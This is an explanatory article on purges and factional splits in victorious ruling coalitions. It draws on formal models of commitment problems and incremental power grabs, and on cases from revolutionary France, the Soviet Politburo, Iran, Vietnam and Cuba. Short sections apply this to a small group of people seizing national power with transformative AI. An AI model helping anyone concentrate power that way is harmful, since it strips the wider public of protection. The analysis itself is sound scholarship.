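# Purges and factional splits within victorious ruling coalitions

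## What is a ruling coalition, and why might it split after winning?

A ruling coalition is the set of people whose joint support keeps a government in power, and who could remove its leader if enough of them acted together. Its members may be generals, ministers, party secretaries, police chiefs or, in a monarchy, relatives of the king. After a coalition takes power by revolution, coup or civil war, some of its members often dismiss, exile, jail or kill others. Political scientists have collected data on these splits and modelled them mathematically. The subject also bears on artificial intelligence, because a small group that used a sufficiently capable AI system to take power would be a ruling coalition too.

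Formal titles are a poor guide to who belongs to the ruling coalition. The Soviet cabinet contained many technocrats who administered the state, while the party's Politburo made the decisions. In South Vietnam after 1965, a board of officers set policy and a separate committee, made up largely of technocrats and junior officers, ran the administration.

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) model a ruler who holds a share λ of all the power in the country and needs a share κ to stay in office. If λ is smaller than κ, he has to recruit allies into the coalition who together hold the difference, κ − λ. A ruler with 30 per cent who needs 50 must find allies with 20. In *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2007) argue that a ruling coalition must be strong enough to beat any rival coalition and must also be self-enforcing,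 which means that no subgroup within it is both able and willing to expel the rest.

A faction is a group inside the coalition whose members act together against other members. A coup is an illegal seizure of power by people within the state, nearly always including soldiers. A purge is the removal of some coalition members by others. Most research studies purges by dictators, but a majority among equals can also purge a minority, and the word covers both here.

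### Losing office, liberty or life

The definition of a purge does not require violence. Goldring and Matthews, in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, give three cases that differ mainly in what happened to the victim: Kim Jong Un executed his uncle Jang Song Thaek in 2013, Xi Jinping imprisoned the provincial party chief Bo Xilai in the same year, and King Salman of Saudi Arabia dismissed the former crown prince Muhammed bin Nayef from his official positions in 2017.

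The same two political scientists have counted how often each fate occurs. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, followed 572 members of 16 ruling bodies between 1922 and 2020, among them the Soviet Politburo, the Nazi cabinet and the Chilean junta. They counted a member as purged only if he lost his seat and every other leading post in state, party and army. Someone who lost the seat but kept a lesser office counted as demoted. By that standard 91 members, about 16 per cent, fell to a purge. The researchers then recorded the worst thing the regime did to each of them within three years:

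| Fate of purged members | Number |
|---|---|
| No further punishment | 28 |
| Exile | 10 |
| Prison or house arrest | 31 |
| Execution | 22 |

So about a quarter of the purged, and just under 4 per cent of all members, died at the hands of the state in that period. These rates can't be applied to any given coalition, because the researchers chose the 16 bodies for variety and available sources, and the Soviet Politburo alone supplies 160 of the 572 people. The three-year limit also excludes later deaths. For example, a Soviet agent murdered Leon Trotsky in Mexico in 1940, eleven years after Stalin deported him.

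Still, the distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to join such a group, or what rules to ask for once inside. Two coalitions may replace their members equally often but differ in whether the losers can retire on a pension.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

Allies who have just won together sometimes fight even though they could share the proceeds. Greed is part of the reason, but a small example shows that two allies can fight even when both would do better by keeping their agreement.

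Suppose two commanders, A and B, have captured a treasury worth 100 that neither could have taken alone, and have agreed to split it equally. Either can still attack the other. A fight destroys 20, the winner takes the remaining 80, and the loser gets nothing. While the two are equally strong, each wins with probability 0.5, so an attack is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 on average. The agreement is worth 50 to each, so both keep to it.

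Now suppose that before the two can divide the money, A will take command of the palace guard, which will raise his chance of winning to 0.8. An attack will then be worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 to him, so he will break his promise. B expects this. A could instead offer to take 64 and leave B 36, and B could believe that offer because A would gain nothing by breaking it. But B expects 40, more than the 36 on offer, from attacking today, while they are still equal. So B attacks, and each can expect 40 instead of the 50 he would have received under the original deal.

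This is a commitment problem. B does not believe A's promise, because A will later gain by breaking it and nobody can make him keep it. A court with its own force would solve the problem. If the court could fine a victorious aggressor 30, A's attack would be worth only 0.8 × 50 = 40, so he would prefer his half of the treasury. B would then have no reason to strike first.

People who have seized a state have no such court. As Boix and Svolik point out, an authority strong enough to hold them to their bargain would also limit the powers they want to monopolise. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) starts from the premises that dictatorships lack any independent authority able to enforce agreements among the main political actors, and that violence is always available as a last resort to settle their conflicts. Meng, Paine and Powell (2022) quote both premises in *Authoritarian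 Power Sharing* and also describe an exception. From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party ran the states of the American South as one-party regimes, but unlike national dictatorships, those states were subject to a higher authority, the federal Supreme Court, which struck down their whites-only primary elections in 1944.

The allies therefore have to punish the ruler themselves, and in Boix and Svolik's account they can do so only by rebelling. In the model, the government yields benefits in good times and nothing in a crisis, and the ruler knows its finances better than his allies do. An ally who stops receiving his share may suspect theft when the treasury is in fact empty. Rebellion is a blunt response to that suspicion, because he can hardly launch a coup as a warning and then call it off if he learns that the ruler was honest.

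One response is to give the allies more. Meng and colleagues object that much of what is called power sharing only transfers spoils, such as salaries, houses, contracts and ministries with large budgets. These don't make allies any safer if the ruler can easily take them back. Allies gain power only when breaking the deal would be difficult or dangerous for the ruler, either because a court or parliament stands in the way or because the allies have guns. But creating a parliament doesn't reassure allies if the ruler could easily close it.

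Guns are more convincing, but a defence minister whose real control of the army deters the ruler from dismissing him can also overthrow the ruler without provocation. The example of the two commanders shows how narrow the safe range may be. An even split of 50 each holds only while neither man's chance of winning exceeds 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. If A has the palace guard, a regiment that raises B's chance from 20 to 50 per cent makes A's promise credible, but one that raises it to 70 per cent gives B a reason to attack, because he could then expect 56 rather than 50.

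### What changes on the day of victory

All this would apply to any group that holds power without a court above it. The problem is worse for a coalition that has just won, because several things that held its members together disappear at about the same time.

A common enemy is the most obvious thing that holds a coalition together before it wins. Conspirators who fail can expect prison or death, so each needs the others to be discreet and competent, and the shared danger often makes them close. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) argues that success undermines their trust in each other. The old government can no longer execute them all because one member betrayed them, and a member who turns on a colleague no longer risks losing the war.

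Victory also gives the coalition something to divide. Before it, posts and budgets are only promises, which can be vague enough to satisfy several people at once, but afterwards only one person can have the interior ministry. The leading plotters have the strongest claim to a large share, and once in office they tend to staff their ministries with their own followers, which makes them harder to remove later. If one of them does fall, his colleagues have less reason to defend him because they stand to inherit his posts.

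After winning, a ruler may no longer need some allies. In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler wants only enough allies to reach the threshold κ. To use invented numbers, if overthrowing the old regime took 70 per cent of the country's power and holding the new one takes 50, a leader with 30 per cent needed allies with 40 per cent for the fight and now needs allies with only 20. The threshold need not fall, however, because a new regime may face invasion or popular revolt. Goldring and Matthews expect rulers who came in by coup to be slower to purge soldiers and security chiefs, because these rulers rely on them against outside threats.

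A coalition can also split over disagreements about aims that its members had agreed to postpone. In Angola in the 1970s, President Agostinho Neto and his interior minister, Nito Alves, fell out over the direction of the ruling party, which Alves wanted to bring closer to the Soviet Union. Neto had him expelled from the Politburo for factionalism but left him free during an investigation, and Alves used the time to organise a coup. The coup failed, though his men killed seven hostages from the leadership. Neto then had Alves executed and removed his alleged associates from the party. It is hard to say how much of the dispute was about doctrine, because according to Goldring and Matthews, Alves also wanted control of the party for himself, which gave him a reason to present his ambition as principle.

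Members of a winning coalition also have reason to be wary of one another, because each knows the others are willing to overthrow a government. In July 1968 Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in Iraq with two other officers, Salih Ammash and Hardan al-Tikriti, who became ministers of the interior and of defence. Within about two years Saddam Hussein, then a lesser member of the ruling council, had persuaded al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was planning a coup. Al-Bakr stripped al-Tikriti of his posts and sent him into exile, where an assassin killed him a year later. Ammash lost his place a year after that and went abroad as an ambassador. Saddam was already al-Tikriti's rival, but his accusation was easy to believe because al-Tikriti had led one coup and commanded the army.

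Researchers picked these stories because they illustrate a split, but most members of governments formed by coups are not purged. Goldring and Matthews traced 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that took power through coups between 1948 and 2000, following them while each body's first leader was in power. They found that 31 were purged, or 36 counting those forced to resign. That rate of 11 or 12 per cent understates the danger over a career, because about a dozen of these governments lasted less than a year under their first leader, and a few only days, which left little time to purge anyone.

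### The same problem with AI

Transformative AI means AI that can do most of the work, including military and administrative work, for which rulers now need people. Its controllers are the people who jointly decide what it does. They might be the heads of the company that built it, the officials who can direct that company, the officers whose forces depend on it, or some mixture. If they came to hold power over a country together, they would have a very large prize to share and perhaps no court able to enforce their agreement. Any of them could end up on the losing side of a split. Surviving it would mean at least staying alive and free. A controller might also hope to keep his property and some say over the system, but he could lose both and still be far better off than the 22 executed men in Goldring and Matthews's data.

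None of the controllers could be sure beforehand of being on the winning side. When people choose rules without knowing which position they will hold under them, which theorists call choosing behind a veil of uncertainty, self-interest favours rules that treat every position tolerably. Controllers who feared one another might therefore agree on safety for anyone who leaves, trial before independent judges, or a veto for each member over certain uses of the system. But they might not agree, and even if they did, the commitment problem would remain, because the agreement might not survive once one of them no longer needed it.

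### Protecting insiders and protecting everyone else

Suppose such rules did appear and did hold. They might protect only the people who wrote them. After the coup of 1973 the chiefs of Chile's armed forces ruled as a junta in which each had one vote, decisions required unanimity and the chair was supposed to rotate. These rules guarded each commander against the others. They gave nothing to the supporters of the government that the junta had overthrown. (They did not protect the insiders for long either. By Goldring and Matthews's account, Augusto Pinochet forced his colleagues to give up rotation and accept majority voting, and later expelled the air force chief, Gustavo Leigh, from both the junta and the service.)

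Whether a rule gives insider or general protection depends on who may invoke it, and against whom. A veto for each member of a ruling council is insider protection, because nobody outside the council has one. A right to trial before independent judges is general protection if anyone accused by the state can claim it, and insider protection if only council members can. The two can overlap, since judges independent enough to acquit a fallen minister may also be independent enough to acquit a journalist, if the journalist's case reaches them. They can also conflict. Boix and Svolik argue that councils and legislatures make dictatorships last longer when they help a ruler and his allies trust one another. If so, a rule that protects a minister from his colleagues may also keep all of them in power over everyone else for longer.

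## How often have revolutionary victors been purged by their own side?

The French revolutionaries' constitution of 1791 barred anyone from investigating, accusing or trying a legislator for what he said, wrote or did in office. In September 1792, after an uprising in Paris had brought down the monarchy, a newly elected assembly, the National Convention, took over the government. Its members began to dismantle this protection within seven months, and by the time the Convention dissolved in 1795, they had expelled, jailed or killed almost a third of their colleagues.

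### France, 1793–1795

The Convention had 767 seats, and two republican factions competed to lead it. The Girondins had about 150 deputies and the Montagnards about 120, so neither could remove anyone without votes from the uncommitted majority. The Girondins were ahead in January 1793. According to *Les régicides*, a French history of the deputies who tried the king, one of their best speakers presided over the Convention and all six secretaries were Girondins.

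On 1 April 1793 the Convention partly lifted its members' immunity from arrest. The Girondins were among the first to use the new power when, less than a fortnight later, they led a vote to send Jean-Paul Marat, a Montagnard journalist, before the Revolutionary Tribunal, a new court for political crimes. Harder (2015), in *Elle n’a pas même épargné ses membres !*, reports that 48 deputies refused to vote because Marat had denounced them so often in print that they considered themselves biased. The tribunal acquitted him.

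Seven weeks later the Girondins lost their own seats. On 2 June armed Parisians surrounded the Convention's hall and demanded the faction's leaders. The deputies, who could not leave even to relieve themselves, voted to arrest 29 of them. How many deputies supported this freely, and which ones, is hard to establish. Simonin, in *Un coup d’estat républicain*, examines how the Convention's minutes for those days were rewritten. Twenty of the accused got away at first, twelve by fleeing at once and eight by escaping from house arrest.

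On 3 October the Convention sent the Girondin leaders to trial and ordered the arrest of more than 70 other deputies, most of whom had protested against the June vote. The tribunal condemned 21 deputies at the end of the month. One stabbed himself in court and the other 20 went to the guillotine. Maximilien Robespierre, by then the leading Montagnard, had praised the Convention for not sparing its own members, but he blocked a trial of the 70 or so protesters. Most of them survived prison and took back their seats in December 1794.

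The Montagnards and their allies then split. In March 1794 the Committee of Public Safety, the small executive to which Robespierre belonged, ordered the arrest of the Hébertists, radicals around the journalist Jacques Hébert. Eighteen people were guillotined on 24 March. Their power lay in the Paris city government, the war ministry and a political club. Almost none of them sat in the Convention, so the deputies did not have to vote on colleagues.

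Eighteen members of the two governing committees signed a warrant for the arrest of Georges Danton and his friends. Danton had helped found the republic and now wanted fewer executions. One deputy asked the Convention to hear Danton before deciding. Robespierre replied that the Convention should grant its members no privileges, and it approved the arrests without open opposition. On 5 April 1794 the tribunal sent 15 people to the guillotine, nine of them deputies. One of these deputies was Camille Desmoulins, who had called for the expulsion of 22 colleagues before the Girondins fell.

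In June a new law seemed to end the Convention's remaining right to protect its members from the tribunal. On 27 July the deputies shouted Robespierre down and voted to arrest him and four others. Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne and Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois, two of his colleagues on the Committee of Public Safety, had earlier signed the warrant against Danton and now helped to bring Robespierre down. All five arrested deputies were dead by the next evening, one by suicide. Robespierre was guillotined with 21 others, and about 70 more people, mostly from the city government, followed a day later.

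The purges continued after Robespierre's execution. Harder counts another 81 purged deputies in the reaction that followed, 72 of them between March and August 1795. The Convention deported two of the losers, Billaud-Varenne and Collot d'Herbois, to French Guiana, where Collot d'Herbois died in 1796. In the summer of 1795, a deputy complained that earlier purges had already hit a hundred colleagues under one set of victors and a hundred under the next, and that people were still demanding more.

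Harder's monthly figures also show that the number of deputies purged is a poor guide to the number killed. In October 1793 the Convention purged 85 deputies, most of whom lived. In the spring of 1794 it arrested only four, and all of them died. An obscure member of a large losing faction therefore had a much better chance of surviving than a prominent member of a small one. At least 232 deputies were purged over the whole period. Harder also cites the historian Michel Biard's count of 96 deputies who died of unnatural causes, though this includes assassinations and deaths on missions outside Paris, which colleagues did not necessarily cause.

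Luck also affected who was purged. Danton had been away in the country, and Robespierre had been ill for several weeks, when their enemies moved against them. In 1795 deputies called out names so hastily that they sometimes put the wrong man on the list, and a single colleague who spoke up could get a name removed. Harder argues that ideology alone cannot explain these purges, since deputies of both left and right purged their opponents, usually when crowds were angry with the Convention and its members wanted to show that they would be severe with their own.

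### The Soviet leadership, 1919–1952

The Bolsheviks waited much longer before killing their own leaders. They seized power in 1917 and had largely won the civil war by 1921, but most executions of senior party members came between 1936 and 1939.

Acemoglu and colleagues traced all 40 people who joined the Politburo, as full or non-voting members, between 1919 and 1952. Twelve survived through 1952. Of the 28 who died, 17 did so in executions that the Politburo itself had decided. Two killed themselves, one died in prison right after his arrest, and an assassin killed one. The economists do not itemise the other seven deaths, which include Lenin's in 1924 and that of Andrei Zhdanov, who had a heart attack in 1948. (Their list may understate assassinations. Killers murdered Sergei Kirov in 1934 as well as Trotsky, so the economists may have placed Trotsky, whom Stalin had ordered killed, among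 the executions.)

Retirement from the Politburo offered almost no protection. In 33 years, only one member, Grigory Petrovsky, left and survived. Eleven of the twelve survivors still held top posts after Stalin died in March 1953.

Stalin had promoted many of the 40 long after the revolution. The seven full members of the Politburo in mid-1924, a few months after Lenin's death, were closer to the original victors, and they fared even worse. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev were executed in 1936, and Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov in 1938. Mikhail Tomsky shot himself in 1936. After Trotsky was murdered in 1940, Stalin was the only one of the seven still alive.

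Voting to execute colleagues gave Soviet leaders no lasting safety. Vlas Chubar, Stanislav Kosior, Pavel Postyshev and Nikolai Yezhov all voted in 1937 to execute Bukharin and Rykov, and all four were themselves executed within about three years. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret such episodes as the result of shifts in the balance of power inside the Politburo.

The killing reached well below the top. In 1934 the party held its "Congress of Victors", with 1,966 delegates. Over the next four years the police arrested 1,108 of them, who were executed or disappeared into the labour camps, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Seventeenth Party Congress*. Nikita Khrushchev gave the same total when he denounced Stalin in 1956. He added that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected at that congress. That means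 about 71% of the Central Committee were shot, while about 56% of the congress delegates were arrested.

Stalin may have had some reason to fear the delegates. A few historians have claimed that regional party secretaries met privately at the congress to discuss replacing him with Kirov, and that Kirov received many more votes than Stalin for the Central Committee. Neither claim rests on firm evidence. Even if both were true, they would explain the arrest of a few organisers better than the arrest of more than a thousand people.

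### Iran after 1979

A similar percentage cannot be calculated for the Iranian revolution, because its winners never formed a body with a list of members. Liberals, clerics, communists and leftist Islamic groups all helped overthrow the shah. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, wanted an Islamic republic under clerical rule. Levitsky and Way (2022) note in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* that many of his allies fiercely resisted that aim. He and his followers removed these allies group by group.

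The liberals lost office first. Khomeini appointed Mehdi Bazargan prime minister in February 1979, but Bazargan resigned in November after militant students seized the American embassy with Khomeini's support. He remained free and later sat in parliament. Abolhassan Banisadr, elected president in January 1980, clashed with the clerical party that controlled parliament. In June 1981 parliament declared him unfit for office, Khomeini dismissed him, and he fled to France.

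By then Banisadr had allied himself with the People's Mojahedin, an armed organisation that mixed Islamic and Marxist ideas and had also fought the shah. The government began executing Mojahedin members in large numbers. A bomb at the headquarters of the clerics' party killed more than 70 people that June, including the party's leader, Mohammad Beheshti, and the government blamed the Mojahedin.

Khomeini's coalition continued to shrink. In 1982 a firing squad executed Sadegh Ghotbzadeh, Khomeini's aide in exile and later his foreign minister, after he was convicted of plotting against the regime. In 1983 the government arrested the leaders of Tudeh, the communist party, although they had supported Khomeini against the liberals. In 1989 Khomeini forced out his designated successor, Hossein-Ali Montazeri, who had protested against the execution of thousands of political prisoners the year before.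 Montazeri later spent several years under house arrest but was free when he died in 2009.

The clerics were generally harshest toward losers who took up arms or whom they accused of planning to. But Tudeh's leaders went to prison even though the party had supported the government. Someone who joined the alliance in 1978 could have had trouble foreseeing which differences would matter, since the clerics and liberals both wanted the shah gone and the details of the new state were still undecided.

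### Victors who mostly spared one another

The American founders quarrelled bitterly after independence, but they hardly ever used the state to kill or imprison one another. None of the 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence died by order of the governments they had helped to found. Some founders killed each other in duels over political quarrels, but these were private fights, not purges. Button Gwinnett, a signer from Georgia, died in 1777 after a duel with a general on his own side, and Aaron Burr, then vice-president, killed Alexander Hamilton in 1804.

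When the winners of an election went after a fellow founder, they had to try him before judges or legislators they could not command. In 1804 the House of Representatives impeached Samuel Chase, a signer who had become a Supreme Court justice, and the Senate acquitted him the following year. In 1807 President Thomas Jefferson's government tried Burr for treason. Chief Justice John Marshall, a political opponent of Jefferson, applied the Constitution's narrow definition of the crime, and the jury acquitted Burr. The losing side could also hope to win the next election, and the states had their own militias. These conditions make the American case a poor guide to what happens when a group seizes a central state and no court or rival government can check it.

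The victors were also mild mainly toward their own side. Tens of thousands of Loyalists, colonists who had sided with Britain, left the country, and many lost their property.

Vietnam's communist leaders mostly did not kill one another, even though the country had no independent courts or competitive elections. Truong Chinh lost the post of party general secretary in 1956 over a violent land reform, but he stayed in the Politburo and briefly became general secretary again in 1986. Vo Nguyen Giap, the army's most famous commander, lost his Politburo seat in 1982 and lived to be 102. The party treated some others more harshly. In 1967 it began arresting dozens of officials and officers whom it accused of sympathy with Soviet policy, and some spent years in detention without trial. Hoang Van Hoan, a former Politburo member, fled to China in 1979, and a Vietnamese court sentenced him to death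 in his absence.

Events before the communists took control of the north in 1954 may be part of the explanation. According to Levitsky and Way, the communists had already destroyed rival nationalist and religious organisations during the war against France. Unlike Khomeini's followers, they did not have to share a government with their rivals after victory. A count of purges that begins on the day of victory will therefore make Vietnam look less violent than one that includes the earlier killings.

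After Fidel Castro's forces took power in Cuba in January 1959, most of his senior commanders survived, many kept their positions, and his brother Raúl eventually succeeded him. But the government imprisoned or executed some prominent revolutionaries. In October 1959 it arrested Huber Matos, a rebel commander who had resigned over the growing influence of communists, and he served 20 years in prison. In 1961 it executed Humberto Sorí Marín, its first agriculture minister, by firing squad for plotting against Castro. In 1989 a military court sentenced General Arnaldo Ochoa, a celebrated veteran, to death for drug trafficking and treason, and the state executed him and three other officers.

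Cuba and Vietnam both had purges under the wider definition used here, though these seldom reached the very top leaders and seldom involved killing. Levitsky and Way write that the two countries had no purges, but they are contrasting them with the huge purges of Stalin and Cambodia's Pol Pot.

### Do revolutions make elites more cohesive?

The saying that revolutions devour their own children dates from the French Revolution, and Stalin's Terror gave it new force. But famous purges are an unrepresentative sample, because historians and novelists have less reason to write about a politburo whose members retire or die of old age. Measuring how common purges are would require a full list of revolutions and a record of what happened to the leaders of each.

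Levitsky and Way compiled a suitable list for a different purpose, to study how long regimes last. From 355 autocracies since 1900, they selected those in which people outside the state had seized power by force and then tried to transform society. Adding two regimes that lasted only months brought the total to 20. They name three in which leaders carried out massive purges of the ruling elite (Russia, China and Cambodia) and four with no such purges (Cuba, Mozambique, Nicaragua and Vietnam).

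The remaining 13 were not all peaceful. They include Angola, where Neto executed Alves, and Albania, where Enver Hoxha's government executed the former interior minister, Koçi Xoxe, in 1949. In 2001, Eritrea's government arrested 11 of the 15 senior party members who had publicly criticised the president and held them without trial. At least six of the 20 regimes killed or jailed prominent members of their own leadership, or seven counting Cuba. A careful search of the rest would probably find more.

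The evidence on how long regimes last is much better. Levitsky, Way, Jean Lachapelle and Adam Casey found in a statistical study that 71 per cent of revolutionary autocracies lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 per cent of other autocracies. In any given year, a revolutionary regime was about a fifth as likely to break down as the others. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives average lifespans from the same research of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the rest. The link between revolutionary origins and durability held after the researchers allowed for economic development, growth, oil wealth and the type of regime. They also counted revolutionary regimes that failed quickly, such as Hungary's communist government of 1919, which lasted less than five months.

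*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) attributes this durability largely to war. Radical governments provoke enemies at home and abroad, and 17 of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Governments that survive the fighting emerge with united parties, loyal security forces and few organised rivals. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way add that a lasting sense of siege gives leaders strong reasons to stay together, because colleagues treat anyone who breaks away as a traitor.

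These figures may not reassure individual members of the coalition, because they describe how long regimes survive, and a regime can easily outlive its founders. Soviet communism lasted 74 years, but only one of the seven full Politburo members of 1924 was alive at the end of 1940. *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, by Sudduth and Bell, finds that taking power by rebellion, with a strong and loyal coalition, can protect a leader from most threats of forced removal. This may put his allies at greater risk, since they have less chance of removing him if he turns on them.

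Levitsky and Way call an elite cohesive if senior officials rarely defect to the opposition, even in a crisis. Conflict inside such an elite can still be extensive and violent, as long as the losers close ranks or keep quiet. On this view, Stalin's purges are evidence of cohesion, because he could kill so many senior people without splitting the party. He also removed about 90 per cent of top military officials in 1937 and 1938 without a challenge from the army.

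But officials may keep quiet after a purge because they believe in the cause, or because the police have just shot those who spoke out. Counting defections cannot distinguish between these reasons, so the order of events matters.

Some of the Russian evidence suggests that cohesion came before terror inside the party. When Lenin became too ill to govern, many expected Trotsky, a war hero who detested Stalin, to succeed him. Levitsky and Way judge that a challenge might have succeeded then, but Trotsky pledged loyalty to the leaders who had excluded him. He and other dissidents feared what a rival party might do to a revolution surrounded by enemies. There had not yet been any mass killing of party members, so terror inside the party cannot explain their restraint.

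Levitsky and Way say that the Bolshevik party had internal conflict and loose discipline in its early years. The party banned organised factions in 1921 and expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev in 1927, nearly a decade before the mass executions. War had probably made the leaders reluctant to split, and the bans and expulsions then made it harder for them to organise. By the time the executions began, few people left in the party were both willing and able to resist together.

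Iran fits the view that purges help create cohesion. Levitsky and Way count it among the revolutionary regimes that had virtually no defections, often for decades. That description fits the core that Khomeini's followers built much better than the alliance of 1979, whose first elected president fled abroad and joined the opposition within about two and a half years. An elite will look united if a study counts only the people who remain after the early removals.

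Vietnam, by contrast, suggests that leaders can remain united without killing one another on a large scale. Its party leadership had no defections throughout the war against the United States. War does not reliably unite the winners, however. The French deputies faced invasion and civil war in 1793, and both gave them grounds to accuse one another of treason. Levitsky and Way's data begin in 1900, so they exclude the French Revolution, and the Convention had no disciplined party to hold it together. The danger of war may unite victors who already have a strong organisation and divide those who lack one, but the 20 modern cases are too few and too different from one another to test that idea very firmly.

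### The range of rates

The groups that historians and economists have counted give these results:

| Group | Period | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 signers of the American Declaration | Their lifetimes | Executed by their own side | 0% |
| 289 members of coup governments | 1948–2000 | Purged | 11% |
| French Convention, 767 seats | 1792–1795 | Died of unnatural causes | 13% |
| French Convention, 767 seats | 1793–1795 | Purged | 30% |
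| 40 Politburo members | 1919–1952 | Executed by Politburo decision | 43% |
| 1,966 delegates to the Soviet congress | 1934–1938 | Arrested | 56% |
| 7 full Politburo members of mid-1924 | 1924–1940 | Died by violence | 86% |

(The French shares are slightly too high, because substitutes replaced some deputies and more than 767 people sat in all.)

Averaging the last column would be meaningless because the figures cover different outcomes and different periods. The Convention lasted three years, while the Politburo count covers 33. The figures also vary a good deal by rank. Among Bolshevik leaders, the figure is 43 per cent for all Politburo members appointed up to 1952 and 86 per cent for the small group that took over from Lenin, partly because the second figure includes murder and suicide.

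The victims also provide far fewer independent observations than their number suggests. Most of the 1,108 arrested delegates were arrested in one campaign under one ruler, and if Stalin had died in 1934 many of them might have lived. For the same reason, adding another thousand Soviet victims would do little to help estimate the next coalition's risk. That would require many more coalitions, including uneventful ones, with a list of members drawn up on the day of victory and the same outcomes recorded for each. Goldring and Matthews have done something close to this for governments that took power by coup, but no comparable count exists for revolutions.

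## How does a ruler escape the control of his allies?

The men who shared the Politburo with Stalin in 1924 failed to stop him from purging them, though allies who can overthrow a ruler ought to be able to do so. Svolik explains in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) how a ruler can get free of such colleagues by taking power from them a little at a time. He returned to the argument in *And Then There Was One!* (2012), a chapter of *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that begins with Stalin's rise.

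### Power taken in small steps

The model has two players, a ruler and a ruling coalition of his allies, who must share power to govern. The ruler's position gives him chances to enlarge his power at the allies' expense. He might appoint his own followers to command regiments, create a guard that reports only to him, or put a loyal man in charge of the files on everyone else. The allies have no court to appeal to, so they can stop him only by threatening a coup.

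Two things weaken the allies' threat of a coup. The allies see only imperfect signs of what the ruler is doing, since a new security service could be meant for use against the coalition's enemies or against its own members. A coup may also fail, and failed plotters usually lose their posts and often their lives. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) summarises Svolik's model, in which a ruler can usurp his supporters' power because they have imperfect information and because promises aren't binding. He can't simply buy the power from them, because they would want payment for years to come and he could stop paying once they could no longer threaten him.

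Each time the ruler gains power unpunished, a coup becomes less likely to succeed, because he has more soldiers, informers or money on his side. Svolik calls a regime a contested dictatorship while the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, and an established dictatorship once he has become too strong for that. He opens his chapter with a similar contrast from Machiavelli, between princes who rule through servants they appoint at will and princes who rule alongside barons whose rank doesn't depend on the prince.

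### When the threat stops being credible

A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows where the change happens. Suppose power in a country is worth 100 a year, with 60 going to the ruler and 40 to his allies. In any year the ruler may try to take another 10. If the allies overthrow him, they will share 60, because his successor will start out weak. If their coup fails, they get nothing.

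Let *s* be the chance that a coup succeeds and *W* what the allies would hold after a successful one. Let *H* be what they hold if the ruler has taken nothing, and *L* what they have left if he has taken more and they let it pass. They don't know which of these is true, so let *p* be the probability they put on his having taken more. A coup is worth attempting if

*sW* > *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

The left side is the average result of a coup, and the right side is what the allies expect if they do nothing. The table shows the ruler gaining power, assuming that a coup's chance of success falls from 60 per cent to 40 and then to 15.

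| Ruler's share | *H* | *L* | *s* | Value of a coup, *sW* | How sure the allies must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 60% | 36 | 40% |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 24 | 60% |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 15% | 9 | No certainty is enough |

At the first level the allies should act if they think it at least 40 per cent likely that the ruler has taken more. At the second they need to be 60 per cent sure. At the third a coup is worth 9, so even allies with proof would do better to accept the 10 they have left. The dictatorship has become established, and in this version the boundary lies where *sW* falls below *L*. (The sums look only one year ahead. Allies who expected the ruler to come back for the last 10 would value it at less than 10, so they would fight on for somewhat longer.)

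The ruler can get past the first level, where a coup is still worth the risk to his allies, because in the only equilibrium he takes power in some years and the allies act on only some of the signs. If fear of a coup always stopped him from taking power, every alarming sign would be a false alarm. The allies would know this and ignore the signs, so he could take more. If he took more every year, they would act on every sign, and he would do better to stop.

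Suppose an alarming sign appears half the time when the ruler has taken more and a tenth of the time when he hasn't. If the allies act on a share *c* of these signs, their coups succeed with probability *s*, and the ruler loses everything in a successful coup, then restraint is worth (1 − 0.1*cs*) × 60 to him and taking more is worth (1 − 0.5*cs*) × 70. With *s* at 60 per cent, the two are equal when the allies act on about 57 per cent of the signs. The allies are willing to act on some signs and ignore others only if *p*, the chance that the ruler has taken more when a sign appears, is exactly 40 per cent. This requires him to take more in about 12 per cent of years. At the second level he takes more in 23 per cent of years, even though the allies act on 76 per cent of the signs, and at the third he takes more whenever he likes.

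In this equilibrium, a ruler can be overthrown even if he takes no extra power. At the first level, six coups in ten are against a ruler who took no power that year. A ruler who never took any would still face a 3.4 per cent chance of being overthrown each year, or about 30 per cent over a decade. So even a ruler with little appetite for power has a reason to seek more of it, because an established ruler doesn't have to worry about his colleagues' mistakes.

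Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a ruler needs five successful power grabs to become established, and that his allies have a 30 per cent chance of detecting and punishing each one. If that risk stays constant, his chance of surviving all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. If the risk falls by six points after each success, from 30 per cent to 24 and eventually to 6, about 36 per cent of rulers survive. The early grabs are the most dangerous for the ruler, although they look the least serious to his allies.

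### How often allies remove the ruler

Coups are by far the most common way for a dictator to lose power against the rules. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik gives these figures for 1946 to 2008:

| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |
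| Total | 303 | |

The 68 per cent figure covers only dictators who left office by non-constitutional means, though people often quote it as covering all who left. It excludes rulers who died naturally or who left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. Gehlbach and colleagues report from the same book that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions. If both counts use the same definition of a non-constitutional exit, coups account for roughly 45 per cent of all changes.

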